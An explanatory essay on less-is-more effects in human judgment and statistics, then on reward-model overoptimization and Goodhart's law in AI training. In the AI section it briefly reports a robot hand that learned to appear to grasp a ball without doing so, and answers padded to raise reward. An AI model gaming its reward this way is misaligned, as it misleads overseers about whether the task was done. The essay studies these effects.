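# The less-is-more effect and the limits of optimization in AI

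## What is a less-is-more effect, and what did the tests find?

A less-is-more effect occurs when, past some point, more information or computation makes judgments less accurate, even if it takes no extra time, effort or money. Such effects are exceptions to the accuracy-effort tradeoff, a long-standing assumption in the psychology of judgment that simple rules of thumb save time and thought but are less accurate. The assumption implies that someone with free information and unlimited time would always do best by using all of the information. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Daniel Goldstein, Henry Brighton and their colleagues have documented less-is-more effects since the 1990s. Two similar claims about AI are that developers can optimize a system too hard against an imperfect target and that longer reasoning can make a model's answers worse. How far the older findings support those claims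 depends on what caused the effects.

The idea of this tradeoff goes back to the 1950s, when Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that reaches that level. He proposed this partly because the best option is often impossible to compute, as in chess.

Satisficing explains why people might settle for a heuristic, a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information, but it gives no reason to expect the heuristic to beat a more thorough method. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton distinguished a less-is-more effect from a tradeoff between accuracy and effort. In a tradeoff, the more thorough method is more accurate but not worth the extra effort, while in a less-is-more effect it has no advantage even if it takes no effort. They used the term to mean that more information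 reduces accuracy beyond some point, not that accuracy keeps rising as information shrinks.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Most of the tests use one kind of task: given two objects, pick the one that scores higher on some quantity, such as the larger of two cities. A cue is a piece of information that helps to predict the answer, for instance whether a city has a major-league football team. In the simplest version every cue is a yes or a no. A cue separates two cities if one has a yes and the other a no, and its validity is its success rate on the pairs it separates:

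validity = correct inferences using the cue ÷ possible inferences using the cue

Suppose a sample contains 40 pairs in which exactly one city has a team, and the city with the team is the larger one in 34 of them. The validity of the football cue is then 34/40, or 0.85.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced the heuristic take-the-best in 1996. It has three rules:

1. Search: go through the cues from the most valid to the least valid.
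2. Stop: end the search at the first cue that separates the two objects.
3. Decide: choose the object which that cue favours.

Tallying simplifies in another way. It uses all the cues but gives them equal weight, counts how many favour each object, and picks the object with the higher count. Here are both heuristics' materials for an invented pair of cities:

| Cue | Validity | Norburg | Velstadt |
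|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts a trade fair | 0.90 | no | no |
| Major-league football team | 0.85 | yes | no |
| University | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Intercity rail station | 0.65 | no | yes |

Take-the-best checks trade fairs first, but the cities do not differ there. It then checks football and chooses Norburg, without using the university or the station. Tallying counts one cue for Norburg and two for Velstadt, so it chooses Velstadt. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for such problems, would estimate a separate weight for each cue from past data and add up the weighted values, so its choice would depend on the weights.

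### Fitting old data and predicting new cases

A method overfits when it fits accidental features of the data used to build it, so it can do very well on that data and badly on new cases. For example, a regression on 40 cities might put a large weight on rail stations because of three unusual cities in the sample. Cross-validation detects overfitting by fitting a method on one part of the data and testing it on another.

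In early comparisons of simple and complex rules in the 1970s, Robin Dawes and others found that equal weights predicted almost as accurately as multiple regression, and sometimes more accurately. Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that distinguished members of Dawes's conference audiences called the results "impossible". But the original researchers had cross-validated only the regression, so they had not tested the two methods in the same way.

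Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein made the comparison fairer in 1999. They assembled 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression, and posed paired comparisons, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, which of two professors earns more, and which of two people has more body fat. They trained each method on half of the objects in a data set and tested it on the other half (Hoffrage, Garcia-Retamero and Czienskowski, 2005, *The Robustness of the Take The Best Configural Heuristic*). Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages, including those for a third heuristic, Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but goes through the cues in random order.

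| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the data best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while each heuristic's fell by four. As a result, it predicted less accurately than both take-the-best and tallying. Minimalist looked up the fewest cues and predicted worst, so looking up few cues was not enough to predict well. Take-the-best also ignores most of the cues, but it requires knowing which one to check first.

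Take-the-best beat regression by only three points, but people were surprised that it won at all. When Gigerenzer and Brighton asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists put take-the-best 5 to 10 points behind regression, and nobody guessed that it would win. The researchers themselves had expected its simplicity to make it slightly less accurate.

Jason Collins notes in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* that take-the-best either beat regression or tied with it in the 1999 contest, depending on the exact specification. Even a tie is hard to reconcile with the accuracy-effort tradeoff, because take-the-best looked up less than a third of the cues.

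### Stronger opponents

Multiple regression is not an especially demanding opponent. It assumes that cues add up in a straight line, and there are many problems where they don't. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, therefore set take-the-best against methods from cognitive psychology and machine learning. They used a standard problem in this literature, the populations of 83 German cities with nine yes-or-no cues for each. The rivals were:

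- a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar pair of cities in memory and copies its answer;
- a relative of that method which lets many stored pairs vote according to their similarity;
- a small neural network with two hidden units;
- C4.5, an algorithm that builds decision trees.

The researchers paired every city with every other in both orders, which gave 6,806 comparisons, and varied the share of these that the methods could train on. Take-the-best outperformed the other methods with limited data and did almost as well as they did with most or all of it. Gigerenzer and Brighton put the turning point at a training share of about 40%. Take-the-best won or drew up to that share, and more information and computation seemed to help beyond it. Chater and colleagues concluded that the methods scored too similarly for the city problem to distinguish them well, and that it gave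 no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as a model of how people think.

However, they tested every method on all 6,806 comparisons, including the ones it had trained on. When 80% of the comparisons were used for training, a method that had only memorized them would have scored well. Brighton reran the tests in 2006 with cross-validation, scoring each method only on cases it had not trained on. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best then beat every rival at every sample size, although every rival had fitted the training data better. Brighton also examined 20 data sets and found that the city result was typical of them.

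One comparison in that work changes only how take-the-best ranks its cues. Ordinary take-the-best ranks each cue by its validity without regard to the others. A "greedy" version picks the most valid cue first, then recalculates the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs that the first cue left undecided, and so on down the list. On new cities, the greedy version was less accurate than the ordinary one, falling to about the level of the machine-learning methods, even though it uses more computation and accounts for the overlap between cues.

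In *Learning From Small Samples* (2015), Şimşek and Buckmann ran a much larger comparison, on 63 data sets of 13 to 601 objects each. They trained every method on half of the objects and tested it on the other half. Logistic regression (regression for either-or outcomes) got 74.7% right, the decision-tree method CART 74.6%, take-the-best 74.3% and tallying 72.5%. A heuristic that used the same cue for every decision, and guessed when that cue did not separate the objects, got 73.4%.

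Take-the-best did not repeat its clean sweep of 2006 in the bigger collection. With that much training data it was very slightly behind, though it was still remarkable how little accuracy it lost. The less-is-more effect survived where training data were scarcest. With only a handful of training pairs, tallying was generally the most accurate method. The greedy result also held up. In 35 of the 63 data sets, the simple validity order beat the greedy order at some sample sizes and never lost to it, while the reverse was true in four.

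Take-the-best also fails on some problems. Hoffrage and colleagues built artificial environments in which an object scores high if it has exactly one of two features, and low if it has both or neither. No single feature helps predict the score, because it depends on the combination. Take-the-best did no better than chance on new cases.

The researchers then tried two remedies. One version of the heuristic could use a few combinations of cues, chosen in advance using causal knowledge. Another could use every possible pair, which gave it up to 64 cues to choose from. The second version did better than the first on the training data but worse on new data, because some of its useless combinations had looked valid by chance. Both versions still did better than plain take-the-best, which used less information, so the original heuristic was ignoring too much in this environment.

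Most explanations of why simple rules can win start from the fact that a simple rule changes less from one sample to the next. But Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that discarding information is never optimal.

### Dividing money equally

The most famous example comes from finance, and its simple rule needs no past data. An investor with N assets puts an equal share of the money into each. The alternative, which goes back to Harry Markowitz, who shared the 1990 Nobel prize in economics, is to choose the mix with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. This requires estimating the expected return of every asset, how much each one fluctuates, and how each pair moves together, which adds up to 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50.

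In *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal division with 14 optimizing models on seven data sets. The models estimated their inputs from a moving window of the previous five or ten years. The researchers judged how each portfolio did afterwards by its return relative to risk, the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in exchange for it, and the amount of trading it required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division, though a model could still do better on a particular data set or measure.

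The researchers also calculated how much data the optimizers would need before they could be expected to outperform the simpler rule. With figures typical of the US stock market, they would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

Gigerenzer has often repeated the 500-year figure, but it deserves some caution. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* traces a long argument in the later literature. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington objected in 2010 that the short moving windows had given the optimizers absurd expectations. In February 2009, for example, US share returns over the previous five years averaged below minus 5%, while a major bond index had returned about 3%. No sensible investor would have taken those figures as a forecast and still held shares. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer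 histories, or even made-up but plausible expectations, the optimized portfolios beat equal division.

Other researchers replied that many of the reported wins for optimization come from data snooping, which means trying many methods on the same historical data and publishing the ones that worked. Collins eventually dropped the claim that the study establishes a need for 500 years of data, but found no clear demonstration that the complex methods are better. Both conclusions seem about right. The study shows that optimizing on poor estimates can be no better than not optimizing at all, but it provides much less evidence about investors who have better estimates.

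### When not knowing is a cue

In all of these contests, the complex method had to learn from a limited sample. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), described a less-is-more effect that does not depend on samples. A person who has heard of only one of two objects can use the recognition heuristic, which is to infer that the familiar object has the higher value. This works when better-known objects tend to have higher values. They asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, and so did all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. Such a small sample proves very little, but the arithmetic behind the example is exact.

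Take N objects, of which a person recognizes n. Let α be the chance of a correct answer when the person recognizes only one object in a pair and picks it. Let β be the chance of a correct answer when the person recognizes both and has to fall back on further knowledge. If the person recognizes neither, the answer is a coin toss. Over all possible pairs, the expected share of correct answers is

f(n) = 2 · (n/N) · ((N−n)/(N−1)) · α + ((N−n)/N) · ((N−n−1)/(N−1)) · ½ + (n/N) · ((n−1)/(N−1)) · β

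The three terms cover the pairs with one familiar object, with none, and with two. Now let there be 100 cities, with α at 80% and β at 60%, and consider someone who recognizes 60 of them. There are 4,950 pairs:

| Familiar cities in the pair | Number of pairs | Chance of being right | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,400 | 80% | 1,920 |
| None | 780 | 50% | 390 |
| Both | 1,770 | 60% | 1,062 |

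That comes to 3,372 correct answers, or about 68%. Someone who recognizes all 100 cities has to use further knowledge on every pair and scores 60%, while someone who recognizes none scores 50%. Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed that if α and β stay fixed as n changes, the effect appears whenever α is greater than β.

In real life they would not stay fixed, since people tend to learn about the big cities first. The researchers simulated this with a program that learned the names of the 83 German cities in order of their fame among 67 Chicago students and took a test on every pair after each new name. The effect persisted. When the program also learned two good cues about each city it recognized, it still did worse knowing all 83 cities than knowing only 23. With nine cues, the curve was nearly flat, with a slight decline at the end.

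The person who knows every name does worse because they can no longer use recognition, which is right 80% of the time, and must rely on knowledge that is right 60% of the time. Someone who learned the last 40 names but remembered which ones they were could still treat those cities as obscure, and would do no worse. The gap between 68% and 60% is not due to overfitting, because the formula uses the true values of α and β rather than estimates from a sample. More data would therefore not close it.

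## Why can ignoring information improve predictions?

To explain why limited samples can put complex methods at a disadvantage, Gigerenzer and Brighton split the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance describe the estimates a method produces when it is fitted to many different samples of the same size. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average estimate. Variance is how much the estimates scatter around their average, measured as the average squared distance from it. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome, which no method can remove.

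Suppose the true temperature for some date is 20°C, and two methods each estimate it four times, using a different sample each time. One method gives 16, 17, 17 and 18. These average 17, so the squared bias is 9, but the variance is only 0.5. The other gives 14, 17, 23 and 26. These average 20, so there is no bias, but the variance is 22.5. Leaving noise aside, the biased method has a mean squared error of 9.5 and the unbiased one 22.5.

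### Fitting a temperature curve

Gigerenzer and Brighton's main illustration uses polynomials, curves whose flexibility depends on their degree. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each additional degree allows one more bend. The researchers fitted polynomials to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. Every increase in degree brought the curve closer to the sample, but degree 4 predicted the other days best.

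Measuring bias requires knowing the truth, so they also invented a location whose temperatures follow a degree-3 curve over the year, and drew samples of 30 noisy observations from it. Polynomials of degree 1 and 2 are biased here because they cannot bend enough to match the true curve, however many samples one averages over. Polynomials of degree 3 or higher are unbiased, but the higher the degree, the more the fitted curve follows the noise in its sample and the more it changes from one sample to the next. Degree 3 predicted best, as expected, but degree 2 predicted better than degree 10, even though only degree 10 can represent the true curve.

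### When take-the-best wins and loses

Low bias cannot explain why take-the-best succeeds, because nearly all of its rivals can reproduce any pattern of choices it can make. If it predicts better than they do, it must have lower variance. To examine this, Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with its greedy version from the German city tests, which recalculates cue validities to account for dependencies between cues.

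They used two artificial environments. In the "binary" environment, an object's cues spell out its score as a binary number. With three cues, a yes on the first is worth 4 points, on the second 2 and on the third 1, and there is one object for each of the eight combinations. The cues are uncorrelated, and each one outweighs all the later ones together. The "Guttman" environment is more like a staircase:

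| Object | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | no | yes | 0 |
| B | no | no | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| C | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| E | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

Here the cues overlap heavily, and no cue ever favours the wrong object.

Take-the-best beat the greedy version in the Guttman environment and lost to it in the binary one. Almost all of the difference in both environments came from variance.

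The three-cue binary case suggests why the greedy version did better there. Across all the pairs each cue separates, the second cue has a validity of 0.75 and the third 0.625, because more important cues often outweigh them. A small sample can easily reverse the order of two figures this close. Among the pairs the first cue leaves undecided, the second cue is always right and the third is right 75% of the time, so the greedy version has a clearer difference to detect. In the Guttman environment, every cue is already perfect on its own, so recalculating corrects nothing and leaves fewer pairs for judging the later cues.

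The binary result makes it harder to predict where take-the-best will do well. Take-the-best lost in an environment where each cue outweighs all the later ones together, even though earlier mathematical work had shown that it is unbiased there. The subtitle of the 2009 paper, *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*, also fits this comparison poorly. Neither version had much bias in either environment, so take-the-best did not win by having more bias. The degree-2 polynomial is a better example of a model that predicts better despite more bias.

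### Few observations, much noise, redundant cues

Small samples favour simple rules because estimates vary more when they are based on fewer observations. Noise also favours simple rules because it gives a flexible method more accidental patterns to fit. Redundancy helps take-the-best because a method loses little by stopping at the first cue if several carry much the same information. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite work by Anja Dieckmann and Jörg Rieskamp, who found that when cues were highly correlated, take-the-best matched or beat a rule that keeps searching until two cues agree.

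The advice on when to use tallying is less clear. A 1975 analysis found that tallying did well against regression when the cues were correlated, there were ten or fewer objects per cue, and the cues together explained at most about half the variation in the outcome. Later work recommends tallying when cues overlap little. Both could be right, because overlap makes regression's weights harder to estimate but also leads tallying to count the same evidence twice.

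In *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, Brighton (2020) gives an example in which the better method depends on the number of observations. The task is to find where a burglar lives from the locations of 15 burglaries in Baltimore County. One method takes the average location. The other calculates a probability for every part of the map, assuming that burglars strike less often the farther they are from home. With all 15 burglaries, the probability map found the home almost exactly, while the average location was about 1.5 km off. But when Brighton gave both methods random subsets of fewer than nine burglaries, the average location was more accurate. It had a large bias at every sample size, but much lower variance than the probability map.

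This is only one burglar, and the exact crossover point means little. Larger subsets of the same 15 burglaries are more alike, and there is only one subset of 15, so the variance would reach zero at that size with any method.

### The Bayesian objection

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules can beat regression, but deny that ignoring information is the reason. Their argument uses Bayesian inference, in which a method starts with a prior, an initial assumption about the answer, and revises it as data arrive. The stronger the prior, the more data it takes to change the answer, and if the prior is infinitely strong, no amount of data can change it. They prove that tallying and take-the-best are both limiting cases of Bayesian inference, reached as the prior becomes infinitely strong.

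The proof for tallying builds on ridge regression, a version of regression that penalizes large weights. It chooses the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error on the training data, where X contains the cues and y the outcomes. The second is the penalty, and θ sets its size. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. The penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for each weight, and a larger θ makes the bell narrower. Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the direction of each cue is known, which cuts off one half of each bell. For example, having a football team may count for a city being large, or not count at all, but never counts against it.

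As the prior becomes narrower, the data have less influence on the weights. Because the prior is the same for every cue, the weights all shrink towards zero while the ratios between them approach 1. The choice between two objects depends only on which has the higher total, so the small size of the weights doesn't affect it. In the limit, the model therefore makes the same choices as tallying, which weights every cue equally.

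Another prior, used for take-the-best, suppresses information about the overlap between cues. When this prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. The model then becomes take-the-best if it follows the strongest cue that separates the objects, or tallying if it takes a majority vote. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores dependencies between cues, but the decision to use only one cue is a separate assumption.

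A range of models with priors of moderate strength lies between ordinary regression and the heuristics. Parpart and colleagues tested this range on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, training on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and averaging the results over 1,000 random splits. Intermediate models beat tallying in all 20 data sets, so giving less weight to the differences between cues worked better than discarding them, as tallying does.

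Regression also beat tallying in these tests, unlike in the original contest, because the researchers had supplied the correct direction of every cue. When the models had to learn the directions from 10 or 20 comparisons, the less-is-more effects returned: tallying beat regression in 11 of the 20 data sets, and take-the-best beat it in 18. Much of regression's error with small samples therefore seems to come from counting some cues in the wrong direction. Even then, intermediate priors usually gave the best results.

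A simple estimation problem has the same structure. Suppose someone wants to estimate a quantity drawn from a population with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation of it contains noise with variance 4. They could ignore the observations and always guess 0, or they could use the sample mean. A third option is to shrink the sample mean towards 0 by multiplying it by n/(n + 4), where n is the number of observations. This is the Bayesian answer if the population figures are correct. The expected squared errors are:

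| Method | Formula | 3 observations | 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sample mean | 4/n | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Shrunken mean | 4/(n + 4) | 0.57 | 0.29 |

With three observations, ignoring the data gives better predictions than the sample mean, even though the sample mean is unbiased, but with ten the sample mean is much better. The shrunken mean, which uses every observation, predicts better than either in both cases. In this example, the less-is-more effect arises only because the sample mean gives noisy data too much weight.

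### Where does the prior come from?

Brighton replies that explanations of this kind assume too much knowledge. Claiming that a heuristic works because its prior matches the environment requires knowing the environment's probabilities. Brighton argues that nobody knows them for problems such as regulating banks or choosing investments, so there is no optimal answer to compare a heuristic with. One can only test methods against each other to see which predicts best. Methods can also succeed with false assumptions. The naive Bayes classifier, for example, treats cues as independent within each category, which they rarely are, yet it often does well with little data.

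Suppose that in the estimation problem the population mean actually averages 2, but the estimator still shrinks towards 0. With three observations, the expected squared error of the shrunken mean rises from 0.57 to 1.88, which is worse than the sample mean's 1.33. Brighton is therefore right that the guarantee holds only if the prior is right. But always guessing 0 is worse still, with an error of 5, because a wrong prior does the most damage to a method that never revises it. Not knowing the right prior is therefore a weak argument for the heuristic.

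Brighton's reply doesn't explain away the tests either. The 20 data sets came from the real world, and Parpart and colleagues did not need to know how the data were generated for the intermediate models to predict best. A better criticism is that they tried 21 prior strengths and used the test results to find the best ones. Someone making a real prediction would have to choose the strength beforehand, and ten comparisons offer little guidance. However, the best strength stayed roughly the same across training sizes, though it could differ from one subject to another.

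Simple rules also contain knowledge that someone had to acquire. Brighton describes a study of how retailers predict which customers are still active. The simple rule counted customers as inactive if they had not bought anything for a set period, such as nine months. It was right for 83% of clothing customers, compared with 75% for a statistical model of buying behaviour. For airline customers the figures were 77% and 74%, and for music customers both were 77%. But the cutoffs came from experienced managers, who had in effect learned a prior over the years.

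In *Robust priors for regularized regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love learn a prior from the data at hand. They first fit tallying or take-the-best to the training data, then run a regression that shrinks its weights towards the heuristic's weights instead of towards zero. With 50 training comparisons from each of the same 20 data sets, this worked reasonably well at every prior strength. Too strong a prior turns the model into the heuristic, whereas too strong a penalty in ordinary ridge regression shrinks the weights to nothing, and accuracy can fall to chance. The prior did have to be sensible, since one made by shuffling regression weights among the cues was not robust.

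These results suggest that heuristics are useful as a first guess that data can correct. They give little reason to keep a heuristic unchanged once there is enough data to improve on it.

### More parameters than data

The number of parameters, meaning the adjustable numbers that training sets, is not a reliable measure of how simple a model is. Take-the-best and its greedy version both only put the same cues in order, yet their variance differs. Very large neural networks are a more striking example. They can have far more parameters than data points and fit the training data exactly, noise included, but still predict new cases well.

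In a toy case with ten data points, a model with 4 parameters cannot pass through every point, but it draws a smooth curve near them. A model with 10 parameters has just enough to hit every point, but its curve swings widely between them, so its predictions for new cases are poor. A model with 10,000 parameters also hits every point, but with a smooth curve.

With 10 parameters, only one solution fits all 10 data points, and its curve may be contorted. With 10,000 parameters, infinitely many solutions fit, and common fitting procedures tend to produce one with small weights, which gives a smooth curve. As the number of parameters increases, the error on new cases therefore falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit all the data, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

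*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2025) uses double descent to reconsider the preference for simple models in science. Its example again uses data from a degree-3 curve. Polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predicted well, while one of degree 20 predicted badly. The 2009 temperature example did not show the second fall in prediction error because a degree-10 polynomial has only 11 parameters for 30 observations, so its error is still rising toward the peak.

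None of this contradicts the formula for total error. Bias keeps falling as parameters are added, but variance rises and then falls, rather than rising throughout as textbooks usually describe. Dubova and colleagues therefore distinguish two meanings of simplicity. A model can have few meaningful components, such as variables or causes, or it can be so tightly constrained that it can fit few patterns in the data. The 10,000-parameter model looks complex in both senses, but the fitting procedure adds a constraint by favouring some solutions over others. This is called implicit regularization, and it works similarly to a prior.

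They leave open how well such models cope with entirely new settings. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, also reject parameter count as the deciding factor. Suppose the data from one hospital follow a straight line plus some curvature, and a second hospital has the same line and the same mix of patients but different curvature. A flexible model applies both the line and the first hospital's curvature to the second hospital, while a linear model applies only the line. They prove that the linear model predicts better at the second hospital if less than half of the curvature carries over.

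For instance, the curvature at the second hospital might have the same shape but only a third of the size. Leaving the curvature out then adds (1/3)², or 1/9, of its original squared size to the error, while keeping it at full size adds (2/3)², or 4/9. The proof assumes that the flexible model has learned the first hospital's pattern perfectly, so the linear model's advantage does not come from lower variance, and more data from the first hospital would not remove it. Lin and colleagues add that a linear model does not protect against changes in the straight-line part.

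## Can an AI system be optimized too far?

When AI developers train a model towards a proxy, a measurable target that only partly matches what they want, better proxy scores usually bring better results at first. Past some point, the results can get worse while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this less-is-more effect overoptimization, and more data of the same kind may not help.

### Reward models

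Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, typically a language model adapted to output a single number, the reward r. A standard formula links the rewards of answers A and B to the choices people make:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

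The probability is 50% if the two rewards are equal and 88% if A's is two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Developers can then optimize against the reward model in two main ways. Best-of-N draws N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces high-reward answers more often.

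The reward model is only a proxy because it learns from a limited number of comparisons, and because people sometimes choose an answer that merely looks right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback and learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways it can happen:

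- Regressional: choosing high proxy scores also means choosing cases where the proxy's error happens to be large and positive.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the proxy and the goal are no longer related in the same way.
- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the proxy, but the intervention does not affect the goal or weakens the link between them.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy.

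Answer length can illustrate two variants of Goodhart's law. In the extremal variant, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, and the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In the causal variant, longer answers were better only because they contained more information, so padding raises the reward without improving the answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the variants tend to appear in order as optimization increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial.

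### Is overfitting the same phenomenon?

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that overfitting and Goodhart's law are the same phenomenon. Someone building an image classifier wants it to label new images correctly, but can only train it to reduce a proxy, a measure of error on a fixed set of images. At first, accuracy on new images improves along with the proxy. Once training has made the improvements that serve both, the proxy continues to improve while accuracy on new images gets worse, often much worse. Sohl-Dickstein called this the strong version of Goodhart's law and saw the same pattern in schools that teach to the test.

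If the two are the same, remedies for overfitting might also work elsewhere:

- choose a proxy closer to the goal, for instance by training on cases that resemble those the model will meet in use;
- penalize extreme or unusual solutions;
- add random noise, which makes small details harder to exploit;
- stop early, when a separate check shows that the goal is getting worse;
- restrict the model's capacity;
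- increase its capacity.

Either decreasing or increasing a model's capacity can reduce overfitting, because overfitting is often worst when a model has just enough capacity to fit its data, a pattern called double descent. Sohl-Dickstein warned against increasing the capacity of institutions, since making them better at pursuing the wrong goals would be a terrible idea.

Gao and colleagues also describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. But a reply to *Constructing Goodhart*, a post that tries to build the simplest possible example of the law, argues that most remedies for overfitting do not carry over to other Goodhart problems, such as those in management.

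### When harder selection still helps

An imperfect proxy does not automatically make optimization harmful. Suppose each answer has a true value drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds an independent bell-shaped error, also with variance 1. The expected true value of an answer is then

proxy score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

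which here is half the proxy score. This is the same shrinkage as in the Bayesian estimation problem. Shrinking every score by half corrects the overestimate, but does not change which answer has the highest score.

The last column of the table adds a rare fault. One answer in 1,000, chosen at random, gets an enormous bonus unrelated to its quality. These bonuses differ so much in size that the answer with the largest one always scores highest.

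| Answers drawn | Winner's proxy score, no faults | Winner's true value, no faults | Winner's true value, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Without faults, drawing more answers always helps, even though the proxy increasingly overstates the winner's quality as the number of draws grows. The proxy's error makes selection less efficient, so it takes about 40 draws to match what a perfect measure would achieve with 10.

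With faults, the true value rises and then falls back to the average, because a large enough draw almost always contains a faulty score. The faults are a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved more generally in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting ever higher scores eventually gives no improvement over an average answer. With independent, light-tailed errors, the true value can keep rising without limit.

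Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, using random strings of text and answers from a chatbot. The rewards looked mostly bell-shaped, so heavy tails probably do not explain the overoptimization observed in practice. They suspect instead that the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large errors for mediocre ones. These errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers that the proxy overrates.

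*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence, but in the cases it covers, the outcome still depends on the tails of the error. When the true value has light tails, optimization is harmful if the error has heavy tails, but if the error also has light tails, the true value keeps rising even as its correlation with the proxy weakens.

A decline can happen without random error. Constructing Goodhart uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that managers judged by the number of nails it made. Making more nails is useful until the factory can increase the number only by making them smaller and weaker. The same discussion includes a numerical example. Someone wants to maximize x + y, where x² + y² cannot exceed 2. They can measure x perfectly but cannot measure y. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, raising x to 1 increases the total from 1 to 2. Any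 further increase in x requires reducing y, and when x reaches its maximum of 1.41, y is 0 and the total has fallen to 1.41.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in language models. Because human judgments are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

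They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which compares the optimized model's outputs with those of the model it started from:

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of output x after and before optimization. For best-of-N, KL is log N − (N−1)/N, or about 1.4 for best-of-10 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL, the best-of-N results followed the curve

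gold reward = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The reward peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β it is worse than with no optimization at all. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. The benefit of a larger reward model is what Sohl-Dickstein's analogy would suggest, but the analogy does not predict the effect of extra capacity in the model being optimized.

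Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimization proceeds, the answers look less like those in the reward model's training data, so its rewards become less reliable.

### How much optimization can the data support?

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the divergence budget, K. The budget is the largest KL divergence from the starting model that developers allow. They found that the gain grows roughly as

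√min(log M, K)

Their theorem gives an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve. The K part of the limit holds because a model that stays close to its starting point cannot become much better than it was at the start. The other part comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n values drawn from a bell curve is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average.

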